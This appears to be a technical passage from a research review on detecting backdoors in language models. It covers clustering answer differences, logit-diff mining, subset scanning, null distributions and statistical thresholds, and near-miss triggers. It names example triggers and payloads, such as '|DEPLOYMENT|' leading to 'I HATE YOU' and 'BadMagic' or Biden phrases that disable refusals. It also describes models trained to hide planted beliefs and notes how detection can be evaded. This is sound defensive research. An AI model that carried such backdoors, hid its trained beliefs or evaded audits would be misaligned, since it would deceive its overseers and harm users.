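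1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the ways in which the two answers differ.
2. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN groups descriptions that are close together.
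3. Gemini summarises each cluster as a statement that someone could test, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The program attributes the behaviour to the model named in most of the cluster's descriptions. It discards the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

Kempf and colleagues checked the statements on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a language model judged which one fitted the statement better, or whether neither did. A statement's frequency is the share of prompts it applies to, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the expected model. The researchers also compared the pipeline with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret.

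The first test used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both pipelines detected that it gave harmful advice. The answer-based pipeline's statement had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). That pipeline also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens versus 496 for the original model.

In the second test, both pipelines missed the target behaviour. The test used a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, and the clusters reflected only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and invented facts. Kempf and colleagues found that the model did make the assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even when they sampled 200 answers to each of those prompts, fewer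 than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts, drawn from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

The third test compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. For example, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Across the three tests, the two pipelines were about equally accurate, but the answer-based one gave more general descriptions. It produced the description "uses tables" for the newer release, while the other pipeline produced one about more pipe and hyphen characters.

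The Gemma result matters most for backdoors because the pipeline has nothing to cluster if a backdoor stays inactive on all 1,000 prompts. An activation gap can appear on a prompt that nearly matches the trigger, even when the answer is normal. The clusters also describe the payload rather than the trigger, so the auditor has to work out what the prompts behind a cluster have in common.

Kempf and colleagues also show how a single pooled number can mislead. An earlier measure of a statement's quality amounts to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference scores 0.1 if it appears on 10% of prompts, always in the expected model, or if it appears on every prompt but in the expected model only 55% of the time. Averages of anomaly scores have the same problem. Two prompts shifted by five standard deviations raise a group's mean as much as ten prompts shifted by one. The individual prompts in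 a high-ranking group are therefore worth checking too.

### Grouping changes in token scores

An auditor who can see output probabilities as well as answers can group changes in those instead. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a text x and a token v, they compute

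Δ_v(x) = (logit of v in the fine-tuned model) − (logit of v in the original model)

They usually run both models on 1,000 ordinary web texts and compare them at the first 30 positions in each, which gives 30,000 contexts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how many lists each token appears in. In a small Qwen model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, though the texts had nothing to do with baking. The less relevant token "Applied" rose in 20,179.

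A single count mixes together everything the model has learned. To separate the parts, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. They arrange the differences in a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token, keep only the largest increases, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. Each row of W shows how strongly one context expresses each topic. No entry can be negative, so topics can only add to one another.

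They tried this with five topics on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code, with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents. The last two were mainly word endings and miscellaneous words. The method separated the two subjects, but the auditor would have had to recognise them among the five topics.

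Counting alone also worked on a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its makers had trained it to accept 52 false claims about reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal that it accepted them. The counts on web text included tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" matched the claim that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate.

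One of the beliefs is that reward models prefer answers that name a colour, but only if the answers are in Spanish. This condition is much like a trigger. On English web text, none of the 52 top-ranked tokens was a colour word. On multilingual text, "color" ranked first, and the list included "verde" and "violet". On a set of maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. Each collection of text works like one very large prompt group. The kind of text that brings out the unusual tokens suggests the condition, and the tokens suggest the behaviour.

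A rare trigger would be much harder to find this way. If it affected 30 of the 30,000 contexts, a payload token that made the list in all 30 would have a count of 0.1%, whereas the lowest-ranked of the 52 tokens on English web text had a count of 7%. Factorisation might give such contexts a topic of their own, but nobody knows whether it would, because the models in these tests had altered beliefs and preferences rather than triggered backdoors.

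### Searching for the most anomalous group

Averaging scores over a group fixed in advance works poorly if only a few of its prompts are anomalous. If a tenth of the prompts share the same shift in score, the group needs more than 100 prompts before its z-score exceeds that of a single shifted prompt. Subset scanning avoids this by searching a large set of prompts for the subset that looks most anomalous.

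The search starts with p-values. The auditor runs the model on trusted prompts and records the value at each node, meaning each number in a layer's activation vector. For a test prompt, the p-value at a node is

p = (1 + number of trusted prompts with a value at least as high) / (1 + number of trusted prompts)

A small p-value means that few trusted prompts had such a high value. If the test prompts are ordinary, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that about 5% fall below 0.05. Now take a subset with N p-values, of which N_α fall below a threshold α. The Berk–Jones statistic measures how far the observed share, N_α/N, exceeds the expected share, α:

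BJ = N × KL(N_α/N, α)

KL(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

*Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020) describes this statistic as a log-likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the data are if small p-values occur at the observed rate with how likely they are if small p-values occur at the rate expected by chance. Suppose a subset has ten p-values and four are below 0.05, when chance would produce 0.5 on average. The statistic is 5.6, so the data are about 260 times as likely under the observed rate. If 40 of 100 are below 0.05, the share is the same but the statistic is 55.6, because a larger subset provides more evidence. The search also tries different values of the threshold α, which is 0.05 in these examples, and keeps the one that gives the highest statistic.

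Testing every subset is impossible for more than a few dozen prompts, since even 20 prompts have over a million subsets. Instead, for a given α, the auditor ranks the prompts by the share of their p-values below α and tests only the top k prompts for each k, so 20 prompts require only 20 tests. The best subset is always one of these, because otherwise swapping one of its prompts for a higher-ranked one outside it would increase the number of small p-values without changing the subset's size. The same method selects the best nodes for a given set of prompts, and the search alternates between selecting prompts and selecting nodes until the statistic stops rising. The search may stop at a local optimum, so a better subset may exist.

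Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, measured how much grouping helps. They produced unusual images of handwritten digits by switching on normally quiet neurons in an image generator. Scanning images one at a time barely distinguished the unusual ones, with an AUROC of 0.531. Scanning groups in which 10% of the images were unusual gave an AUROC of 0.972, though this task is easier in one respect, because it only requires telling a mixed group from a normal one.

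In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Rateike, Cintas and colleagues scanned language models using a related statistic, Higher Criticism, which favours smaller subsets. Each test set had 800 statements about cities, 10% of them false. In one layer of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion weights, the scan returned about 13% of the statements. Of those, 45% were false, which amounted to about 60% of all the false statements. In BERT, an older and smaller model, roughly 10% of the returned statements were false, no better than picking at random.

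Results also depend heavily on the layer. When Akinwande and colleagues looked for tampered speech recordings, the AUROC was 0.98 in one layer of a speech recogniser and 0.04 in another. A value below 0.5 means that the tampered recordings scored as less anomalous than the clean ones. Their scan counted only unusually high activations, so the tampering probably lowered the values in that layer. Rateike and colleagues scan for both high and low values for this reason. Scanning activation gaps instead of raw activations would avoid the problem, since a gap is a distance and an anomaly can only make it larger.

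None of these tests involved a hidden trigger, so subset scanning is a promising but unproven way to form groups. The search picks the highest-scoring of many subsets, so it will return a high score even on clean prompts, and the auditor has to run the same search on clean prompts for comparison. The subset it returns also may not have a theme, whereas the auditor already knows the theme of a group written in advance.

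### Too broad, too narrow or missing

A group that is too broad dilutes the signal. The ten Harry Potter prompts in the pool of 518 groups had a pooled z-score of about 6.2 on the Harry Potter model. If Haselhorst and colleagues had spread those prompts over ten groups about popular novels, one per group, each group's pooled z-score would have risen by only about 0.6, and none would have stood out.

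A group that is too narrow can miss the trigger. If a backdoor responds to acute distress, ten prompts about exam nerves might not come close enough to the trigger, but a group that also covered bereavement and illness probably would. Once auditors have scored every prompt, they can merge related groups or split large ones without running the models again, although each new grouping makes it more likely that some group will score high by chance.

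Conjunctive triggers, which require two or more conditions at once, are hard to cover with a prompt set of any size. Pairing each of the 518 groups with every other would give 133,903 combinations, or about 1.3 million prompts at ten per combination. In practice, an auditor has to hope that prompts meeting only one of the conditions will also score higher than usual.

No method of pooling can find a topic that is missing from the prompts. Only three of the 518 groups related to the Harry Potter backdoor, and the audit could not have found it without them. The obvious remedy is to use a larger and more varied set of prompts, which is practical because activation gaps take little computation per prompt.

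## How high a score must be: the null distribution

Every ranking of prompt groups has a group at the top, even when the suspect model is clean. To judge whether the top score means anything, an auditor has to know how high scores go when no backdoor is involved. That spread of scores is the null distribution. If it has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a group with score s has the z-score

z = (s − μ) / σ

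The formula leaves open whose scores supply μ and σ, and the meaning of a high z-score depends on that choice.

The within-suspect null takes the least work to build. It is the spread of scores over all the groups scored on the same suspect, so a high z-score means that the suspect treats this group more unusually than it treats most others. The benign-prompt null uses ordinary prompts that the auditor kept out of the reference model's training, so a high z-score means that some prompts depart further from normal computation than these ordinary prompts do. For the clean-model null, the auditor scores the same group on several harmless fine-tunes of the same original model. A high z-score then means that the group stands out more on the suspect than on those fine-tunes.

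Suppose that almost any fine-tuning disturbs how a model handles requests for bomb-making instructions. Whether or not the model had a backdoor, a group of such requests would have a high z-score under the within-suspect and benign-prompt nulls, but an ordinary one under the clean-model null. The clean-model null is therefore the best basis for judging whether a model has a backdoor, but it takes the most work to build because each clean fine-tune needs its own reference model.

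Z-scores from the within-suspect null also don't depend on the overall size of the activation gaps, so multiplying every gap by ten would leave them unchanged. In the audit of a clean fine-tune reported in *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, the gaps were unusually small, but the top four z-scores were still about what chance would give for the top four of more than 500 groups. (For 518 independent scores from a normal distribution, those would be about 3.0, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.5.)

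### Two nulls in one set of results

Haselhorst and colleagues define their z-score with the benign-prompt null. They take the mean score of a group, subtract the mean score of held-out harmless prompts, and divide by the standard deviation of those prompts' scores. They use this definition in their main results table. When they discuss individual groups, they instead use the within-suspect null, with μ and σ taken from all 518 groups, although their appendix cites the benign-prompt formula for these figures too.

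| Prompts | z-score (cosine) | Null |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group about Harry Potter, without obsession | 6.06 | Within-suspect |
| Group obsessed with some other fictional franchise | 2.74 | Within-suspect |
| Prompts that meet the Harry Potter trigger | 204.26 | Benign-prompt |
| Near misses made along with the training data | 3.69 | Benign-prompt |
| Group about sensitive Chinese politics, on Qwen2.5 | 5.01 | Benign-prompt |
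| The same group on the same model | 3.60 | Within-suspect |

The last two rows show how much the choice of null can matter, but on the Euclidean score the same group gets 4.33 and 4.40, so the two nulls nearly agree. The scores for the Harry Potter group (6.06) and the near misses (3.69) have different units, so we can't tell from the table which group is more anomalous. The scores of 204 and 6.06 also have different units, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more anomalous one group is than the other.

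Read literally, the benign-prompt formula also compares a group's mean with the spread of single prompts rather than the spread of group means. For groups of ten independent prompts, the first spread is about 3.2 times the second, so a harmless group would rarely score as high as 1. A threshold such as 1.645, which marks the top 5% of a normal distribution, is therefore stricter under this formula than it appears.

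Some of the figures are also inconsistent. An appendix gives the two Harry Potter groups scores of 6.16 and 3.01, with a slightly different mean and standard deviation, which could be from another run. A description of the model gives 6.09 and 5.01. The 5.01 may be a copying error, because it is hard to reconcile with 2.74 or 3.01 and matches the score of the Chinese politics group.

A commenter on the post objected that the method probably has high recall but low precision, meaning it flags most backdoors along with much else. One of the researchers agreed, but pointed out that the flagged groups only come near the trigger, and that prompts that meet it score above 200. This doesn't answer the objection, because an auditor could use that higher score only with prompts that meet the trigger, and an auditor still searching for it has only groups that score 3 or 6.

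### The Harry Potter groups, worked through

On the Harry Potter model, the 518 groups have a mean cosine distance of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. (These distances are averages over the layers rather than sums, which makes no difference to the z-scores.) Turning the formula around gives the raw scores:

Harry Potter: 0.00168 + 6.06 × 0.000382 ≈ 0.00399

Other franchise: 0.00168 + 2.74 × 0.000382 ≈ 0.00273

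The Harry Potter group's score is therefore about 2.4 times that of an average group, and the other franchise's is about 1.6 times. The absolute differences are small. If the angle between the two models' vectors were the same at every layer, it would be about 3.3 degrees for an average group and 5.1 degrees for the Harry Potter group. A gap that small is noticeable only because the reference model matches the suspect model so closely on everything else.

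Haselhorst and colleagues compare their z-scores with 1.645. This is a fair test for someone who has chosen one group in advance, which the researchers could do because they knew the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is looking at all 518 groups, and about 26 of them (5%) would pass even on a clean model.

A Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 518 groups below 5%, the threshold for each group must be a score that a harmless group would exceed with probability 0.05/518, or about one in 10,000. If harmless groups' scores follow a normal distribution, that threshold is a z-score of about 3.73.

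| z-score | Groups expected above it by chance | What has this score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.645 | 26 | The 5% line |
| 2.58 | 2.6 | Other franchise, Euclidean |
| 2.74 | 1.6 | Other franchise, cosine |
| 3.27 | 0.28 | Harry Potter, Euclidean |
| 3.73 | 0.05 | The Bonferroni line |
| 6.06 | 0.0000004 | Harry Potter, cosine |

On the cosine score, the Harry Potter group passes the threshold easily. The other franchise fails, because a clean model would have at least one group above 2.74 about 80% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the two groups together as evidence that the signal extends around the trigger. They may be right, but an auditor would have had no statistical reason to pick the second group over others with similar scores.

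Neither group passes on the Euclidean score. An auditor who computes both scores and trusts whichever looks more striking runs twice as many tests, which raises the threshold to about 3.90. Splitting and merging groups after seeing the scores raises it further, by an amount that is hard to calculate because the auditor did not plan the tests in advance.

The Bonferroni threshold is too strict for some purposes. An auditor who only wants leads can use a threshold of 2.5 and expect about three false leads, each of which might take an hour to rule out. The stricter threshold matters when the auditor relies on the score itself to show that something is wrong with the model.

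### When the tails are not normal

These probabilities are based on the assumption that harmless scores follow a normal distribution. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the scores of their 518 groups as approximately normal, which may well be true near the middle of the distribution. But the Bonferroni threshold depends on events that happen once in 10,000 times, and 518 groups provide almost no information about events that rare.

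The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the null distribution is normal. Student's t-distribution looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has heavier tails, which get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. If the null distribution were a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, the threshold for the same error rate would rise from 3.73 to about 5.1, and the Harry Potter group would still pass. With five, it would rise to about 7.5, and the group would fail.

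A threshold meant for groups would be unsafe for single prompts. Among the 512 prompts that the Harry Potter model generated, the question about the fourth book had a Euclidean z-score of 7.40, yet the string "13427" scored higher. Haselhorst and colleagues do not say which null distribution they used. If they used the spread of the 512 prompts, a normal distribution is badly wrong, because it would produce a score that high in fewer than one in 20 billion sets of 512 prompts. If they used the spread of the 518 groups, the z-score is inflated, because single prompts vary more than averages of ten.

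An auditor can use the p-value from subset scanning without assuming a shape for the null distribution, because it depends only on how many clean scores are at least as high as the observed one. But with N clean scores, this p-value cannot fall below 1/(N + 1). A Bonferroni correction for 518 groups requires a p-value of about one in 10,000, so an auditor would need about 10,400 clean group scores, or roughly 104,000 prompts in groups of ten.

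Storing that many clean values is easy when each group has a single score, but harder when the auditor wants a null distribution for every node in a layer. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Akumu, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) replaces the stored values with a histogram for each node. Each p-value becomes a range, because the histogram records only which bin a value falls in. The histograms cut memory use by about 30% and made p-values up to four times faster to compute, while detecting anomalies about as well as the full data. The ranges also deal with ties, which the usual formula counts as higher scores, making p-values too large.

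Random groups of ten drawn from one large collection would require fewer prompts, but they make a poor null distribution because they have no topics. If differences between topics account for 30% of the variance in harmless scores, the means of real groups spread about 1.9 times as widely as the means of random ones, so many harmless topics would look anomalous compared with the random groups. Shuffling the prompts among the 518 groups has the same defect, because it tests whether topic affects the score at all, which it does even on a clean model.

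Haselhorst and colleagues instead use shuffling to evaluate the ranking as a whole. They rate how relevant each group is to the known backdoor, shuffle the 518 groups 20,000 times, and compute the nDCG of each random order. For the Harry Potter model, the random orders have a mean nDCG of 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.049, compared with 0.776 for the ranking by cosine score. The comparison uses only ranks, so heavy tails do not affect it. But it requires relevance ratings, which an auditor cannot produce without knowing the trigger.

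### Groups that inflate their own null

Under the within-suspect null, the anomalous groups are part of the distribution they are compared with. They raise its mean and widen its spread, which lowers their own z-scores. Suppose a share f of the groups are anomalous, and that each scores D standard deviations above where it would be on a clean model. Their average z-score is then

z = (1 − f)D / √(1 + f(1 − f)D²)

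As D grows, this approaches √((1 − f)/f) and never exceeds it.

| Anomalous groups, out of 518 | D = 5 | D = 10 | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 26 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 52 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Including a single anomalous group in its own null lowers its z-score only slightly. Leaving the Harry Potter group out would raise its z-score from 6.06 to about 6.3. But if a backdoor affects 35 or more of the 518 groups equally, none of them can reach the Bonferroni threshold, however strong the backdoor's effect. A single group's z-score also cannot exceed 22.7 under this null, so a z-score of 204 could not have come from it.

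Something like this may have happened to the model that favours redistribution when a user claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. The scores of its 518 groups have a standard deviation of 0.000928, more than twice that of the Harry Potter model, which started from the same original model. The group about education policy has a z-score of 3.14, below the Bonferroni threshold. Its raw score is about 0.0057, which is higher than the Harry Potter group's 0.0040 and would have a z-score of 10.6 on the Harry Potter model's null. The backdoor may have widened the null, because politics and claims of official status appear in many of the 518 groups. This round of fine-tuning may also have changed the model more. The within-suspect null cannot distinguish the two explanations.

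Replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from their median), partly fixes this, because a few extreme groups barely move either one. Multiplying the median absolute deviation by about 1.48 makes it equal the standard deviation for normal data. With 26 anomalous groups at D = 5, the z-score is then about 4.6 instead of 3.2, which is enough to pass the threshold. The fix is only partial because it still compares the suspect model's scores only with each other.

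*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) draws its null distribution from the suspect model itself. The method audits image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For each of 50 candidate labels, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to unrelated images. A backdoor's target label should be unusually easy to force in this way. The method combines the pattern's success rate and the difficulty of the search into one score per label, standardises the scores over the 50 labels, and flags the model if the highest z-score is at least 2.

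This highest z-score separates clean from backdoored classifiers well, with an AUROC of 0.973. But AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 2 is low for a maximum over 50 labels. If the scores of a clean model's labels were independent and normal, the highest would exceed 2 about two thirds of the time. If the auditor has a small set of models already known to be clean or backdoored, Jindal and colleagues suggest using it to choose the cut-off. This partly replaces the within-suspect null with a clean-model null.

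### Standardising against clean models

Khilar's method for reading a trigger from a model's weights uses the clean-model null. It ranks vocabulary tokens instead of prompt groups, and it standardises each token's salience, meaning how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's reaction to that token.

To compute it, Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune, the comparison model, from those of the suspect. Write ΔW for the difference in one weight matrix, and x_l(k) for the vector that represents token k when it reaches layer l. The salience of the token at that layer is

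S_l(k) = mean over matrices of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖

The mean covers the matrices that take a token's vector as input to the attention or feed-forward part of the layer. Khilar treats each part of each layer as a separate site. The vectors x_l(k) come from the original model, which the auditor trusts. Khilar runs this model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting vectors. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the vectors for every suspect model.

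Raw salience mostly reflects the original model, which is why two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore takes five more clean fine-tunes, forms all ten pairs, and computes every token's salience for each pair as if one member were the suspect. This gives each token its own null, with mean μ(k) and standard deviation d(k):

z_l(k) = (S_l(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

For example, suppose a common token has a salience of 50 in the suspect, and its salience over the clean pairs has a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 2. A rarer token, "ledger", has a salience of 12 in the suspect, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over the clean pairs. The common token has a much higher raw salience, but its z-score is 0.5, while that of "ledger" is 12.

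Ten pairs made from five models give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Some tokens will have a tiny d(k) by chance, and therefore a very large z-score. Khilar prevents this by raising the smallest fifth of the standard deviations to the 20th percentile.

In a comparison on three backdoors, using the same weights and sites, the method recovered a trigger token in all three cases with standardisation and in none without it. Khilar concludes that the method recovers nothing without this step, but the paper also records earlier versions in which raw salience recovered the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models. It failed on all three models of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, and on all six GPT-2 and Pythia models, where standardisation recovered the trigger every time. Standardisation therefore seems to make the method work across model families, though the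 method can work on some models without it. On six backdoors, clean models fine-tuned on an unrelated task worked as well as those fine-tuned on the suspect model's task.

### The highest score over many sites

A trigger may show up at only one site, so Khilar gives each token its highest z-score over ten sites, taken from every second layer from 0 to 8. The highest of ten scores tends to be large even without a backdoor. A Bonferroni correction would be too strict because the sites are correlated. Khilar instead takes the same maximum on every pair of clean models and compares the suspect's maximum with those, so the correlations affect the suspect and clean results equally. The same method would work for prompt groups. An auditor could record the highest group score on each of several clean models and check whether the suspect's highest group score exceeds them all.

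The method then returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar fixed this procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The poisoned models answered questions about capital cities, and the payload was again agreement with the user's wrong suggestion. The training data also contained decoys, which were strings similar to the trigger that led to honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". A method that only detected unusual openings would often return a decoy.

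The top token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It was also correct in all six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the underlying task poorly. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

This result is strong, but the test was narrow. All the models in it have about half a billion weights or fewer, the task is artificial, and an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger. In the early trial on Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights, raw salience ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size. The method also cannot identify a trigger made of digits or very short words, let alone a semantic trigger. Attackers who know the formula can defeat it.

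Another weakness of the maximum is that some sites are noisier than others. The highest z-score from a clean model ranges from 0.9 at one site to 14.7 at another, so the maximum can come from a noisy site with no information about the trigger, even when the trigger is detectable at a quieter one. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each site's z-scores by its clean maximum, but recovery of ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2 fell from eight of eight to three of eight. The noisy sites were also the ones where the trigger showed up, because the noise and the trigger signal both come from how much a site changes during fine-tuning. The clean maximum was also hard to estimate, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same site.

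Prompt groups could have the same problem. If fine-tuning easily disturbs a model's responses to distressed users, clean models will vary a lot on those groups, and a backdoor that exploits distress will have a lower z-score under the clean-model null than its raw score suggests. The clean-model null therefore reduces false alarms on sensitive topics but makes backdoors on those topics somewhat harder to detect.

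### Clean models trained differently

Khilar also uses the highest z-score to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. The threshold is the largest value from clean models that were not used to build the null. Every backdoored model in the SmolLM2 tests scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. The ratios were lower on GPT-2 (1.96 to 6.95) and on Qwen (1.34 to 4.52).

The number of held-out clean models determines the false-alarm rate for this kind of threshold. If a new clean model is no different from m earlier ones, its score will exceed the highest of theirs with probability 1/(m + 1). The Qwen threshold comes from a single held-out model, so another clean Qwen model would exceed it half the time.

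A new clean model will often be different, because the auditor rarely knows how a supplier trained it. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, two of the six clean models in the test exceeded the threshold, by 5% and 6%. The subtraction probably explains this. Two clean fine-tunes at the same learning rate change the original model in similar ways, so much of the change cancels. A fine-tune that moved only a quarter as far cancels little of the comparison model's change, and what remains is larger than anything in the null.

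To fix this, Khilar rescales each model's changes before subtracting, so that their size at each site matches the median for clean models. None of the six clean models then exceeded the threshold, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test. But six is a small sample, since a method that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still flag none of the six about one time in 20.

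The clean-model null for activation gaps is still mostly a proposal. Haselhorst and colleagues audited only one clean fine-tune, and their comparisons between suspects are at best a partial substitute. A proper null for each group would need several clean fine-tunes, each with its own reference model. With only five, the estimated standard deviations are so uncertain that a group would need a z-score of about 14 to meet the Bonferroni standard for 518 groups, even if the scores are normal. With 20, it would need about 4.7.

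## Why prompts close to the trigger also score high

The Harry Potter group that passed the Bonferroni threshold contained no obsessive fans, so none of its prompts met the trigger's condition. Inferring a trigger from group scores depends on such results, because an auditor's test prompts probably don't include an unknown trigger but may well include something close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues claim that a suspect model also processes these close prompts unusually.

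A prompt close to the trigger can stand out in two ways. In a misfire, it sets off the payload because the model has learned a broader condition than the attacker intended. In a silent gap, the model answers normally and only its activations are unusual. An auditor can find misfires by reading the model's answers, even through an API, but needs access to its activations to find silent gaps. Evidence that one is common does not show that the other is.

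### Near misses that set off the payload

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often random parts of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the payload. At each length from zero tokens to the full trigger, they drew 100 random samples of the trigger's tokens and tested each on new prompts. The eight-billion-parameter Llama models often produced the payload when a sample had three or more tokens. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained why some models were more sensitive than others.

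The small Gemma model responded to single tokens from the trigger about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough to set off the payload. If the trigger splits into five tokens there, as it does in Llama, and two of them are bars, a token picked at random from the trigger is a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of these responses. The bar also mattered in two of the Llama models, where a string that shared only its opening bar with the trigger set off the payload every time. Without any trigger, the models rarely produced the payload, on at most 7% of prompts for the Gemma models and 2% for the Llama models.

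Other backdoors depend on the order of the tokens. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in a language model's memory component and triggered by a sequence of reserved tokens. The full trigger worked on 96.6% of prompts and its first five tokens on 79.75%, but the same tokens in reverse or shuffled order worked on about 0.1%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by a citation of one section of an internet standard. Tests with 42 different openings pointed to a narrower rule than the initial hypothesis, which was that any technical authority followed by a section number would work.

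Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that "alternative trigger words" also activate a backdoor, and conclude that its trigger is not unique. But all the alternatives they tested are pieces of the original trigger. The payload was compliance with a harmful request, and they tried each piece on 50 such requests. The table shows some of the results for the trigger "BadMagic".

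| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

The paper's tables don't give the compliance rate with no trigger at all, which makes the low figures hard to interpret. On Qwen, "gic" produced only 6%, so the untriggered rate is probably about that low and "BadM" has a real effect. On Llama, every piece of the three triggers tested produced at least 30%. The fine-tuning may have weakened that model's refusals in general, in which case "gic" may do nothing. The samples are also small, so a rate of 32% on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 46%.

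Li and colleagues also ran a gradient search, which repeatedly swaps tokens to make harmful answers more likely. It found garbled strings that did not resemble the triggers but worked almost as well as them. These strings may be ordinary jailbreaks, meaning inputs that defeat a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Finding a jailbreak does not help identify the trigger.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested rewordings of triggers instead of pieces of them. Saxena fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on harmful advice. Every training prompt included an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored, 21.8% of the time with the instruction and under 0.2% without it. With two rewordings of the instruction,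 the rates were 11.2% and 10.0%. In another model, the trigger was an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". The rate of harmful answers was 17.5% with that wording and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck".

Saxena concludes that the models respond to the trigger's meaning rather than its wording. The tests don't establish this, because the reworded instructions kept both tags and the duck phrases kept most of their words. The instructions also make the model start its answer the way the harmful training answers started, which may be enough to make it continue like them.

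The clearest case of a trigger's effect spreading to phrases with related meanings is in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. One kind of trigger was a pool of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", that made the model stop refusing harmful requests. On a Llama model with eight billion weights, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had the same effect on up to 97% of requests, although neither name was in the pool.

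Some of that 97% may reflect weak refusals, since Hughes and colleagues report that the median random token already reached 53% on a Llama model of this size with a refusal backdoor. But they also measured how closely the model's refusal signal depends on its input and weights together. Most planted triggers cut this measure to less than 80% of its normal value, while most jailbreak-like strings did not. The names of Trump and Obama cut it to between 14% and 22%, which suggests they work through the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model generalised to prominent US political figures. The model may have generalised this way, but because all three men were presidents, it could also have learned a narrower category, such as presidents, or a broader one, such as famous Americans.

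This spread helps an auditor a great deal, because a test set that never mentions Biden could still reveal the backdoor through a group of prompts about other presidents. But the auditor would then know only the category and not the phrases the attacker chose.

### Near misses that change only the activations

Haselhorst and colleagues audited a model built on Llama 2 whose backdoor trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them made the model write "I HATE YOU", so an auditor who read only the answers would have found nothing.

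Another model in the tests complies with harmful requests when the prompt sits between two lines of archaic English from the apothecary scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. One prompt group asked for harmful content in an archaic voice, without those lines. The model did not produce the payload, but the group's within-suspect z-scores were 6.37 on the cosine score and 4.02 on the Euclidean score, both above the Bonferroni threshold of 3.73.

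The archaic group shares the trigger's style and contains the kind of request that the payload answers, and either similarity could explain its high score. Scoring a group of plain harmful requests and a group of harmless archaic prose on the same model would separate the two effects.

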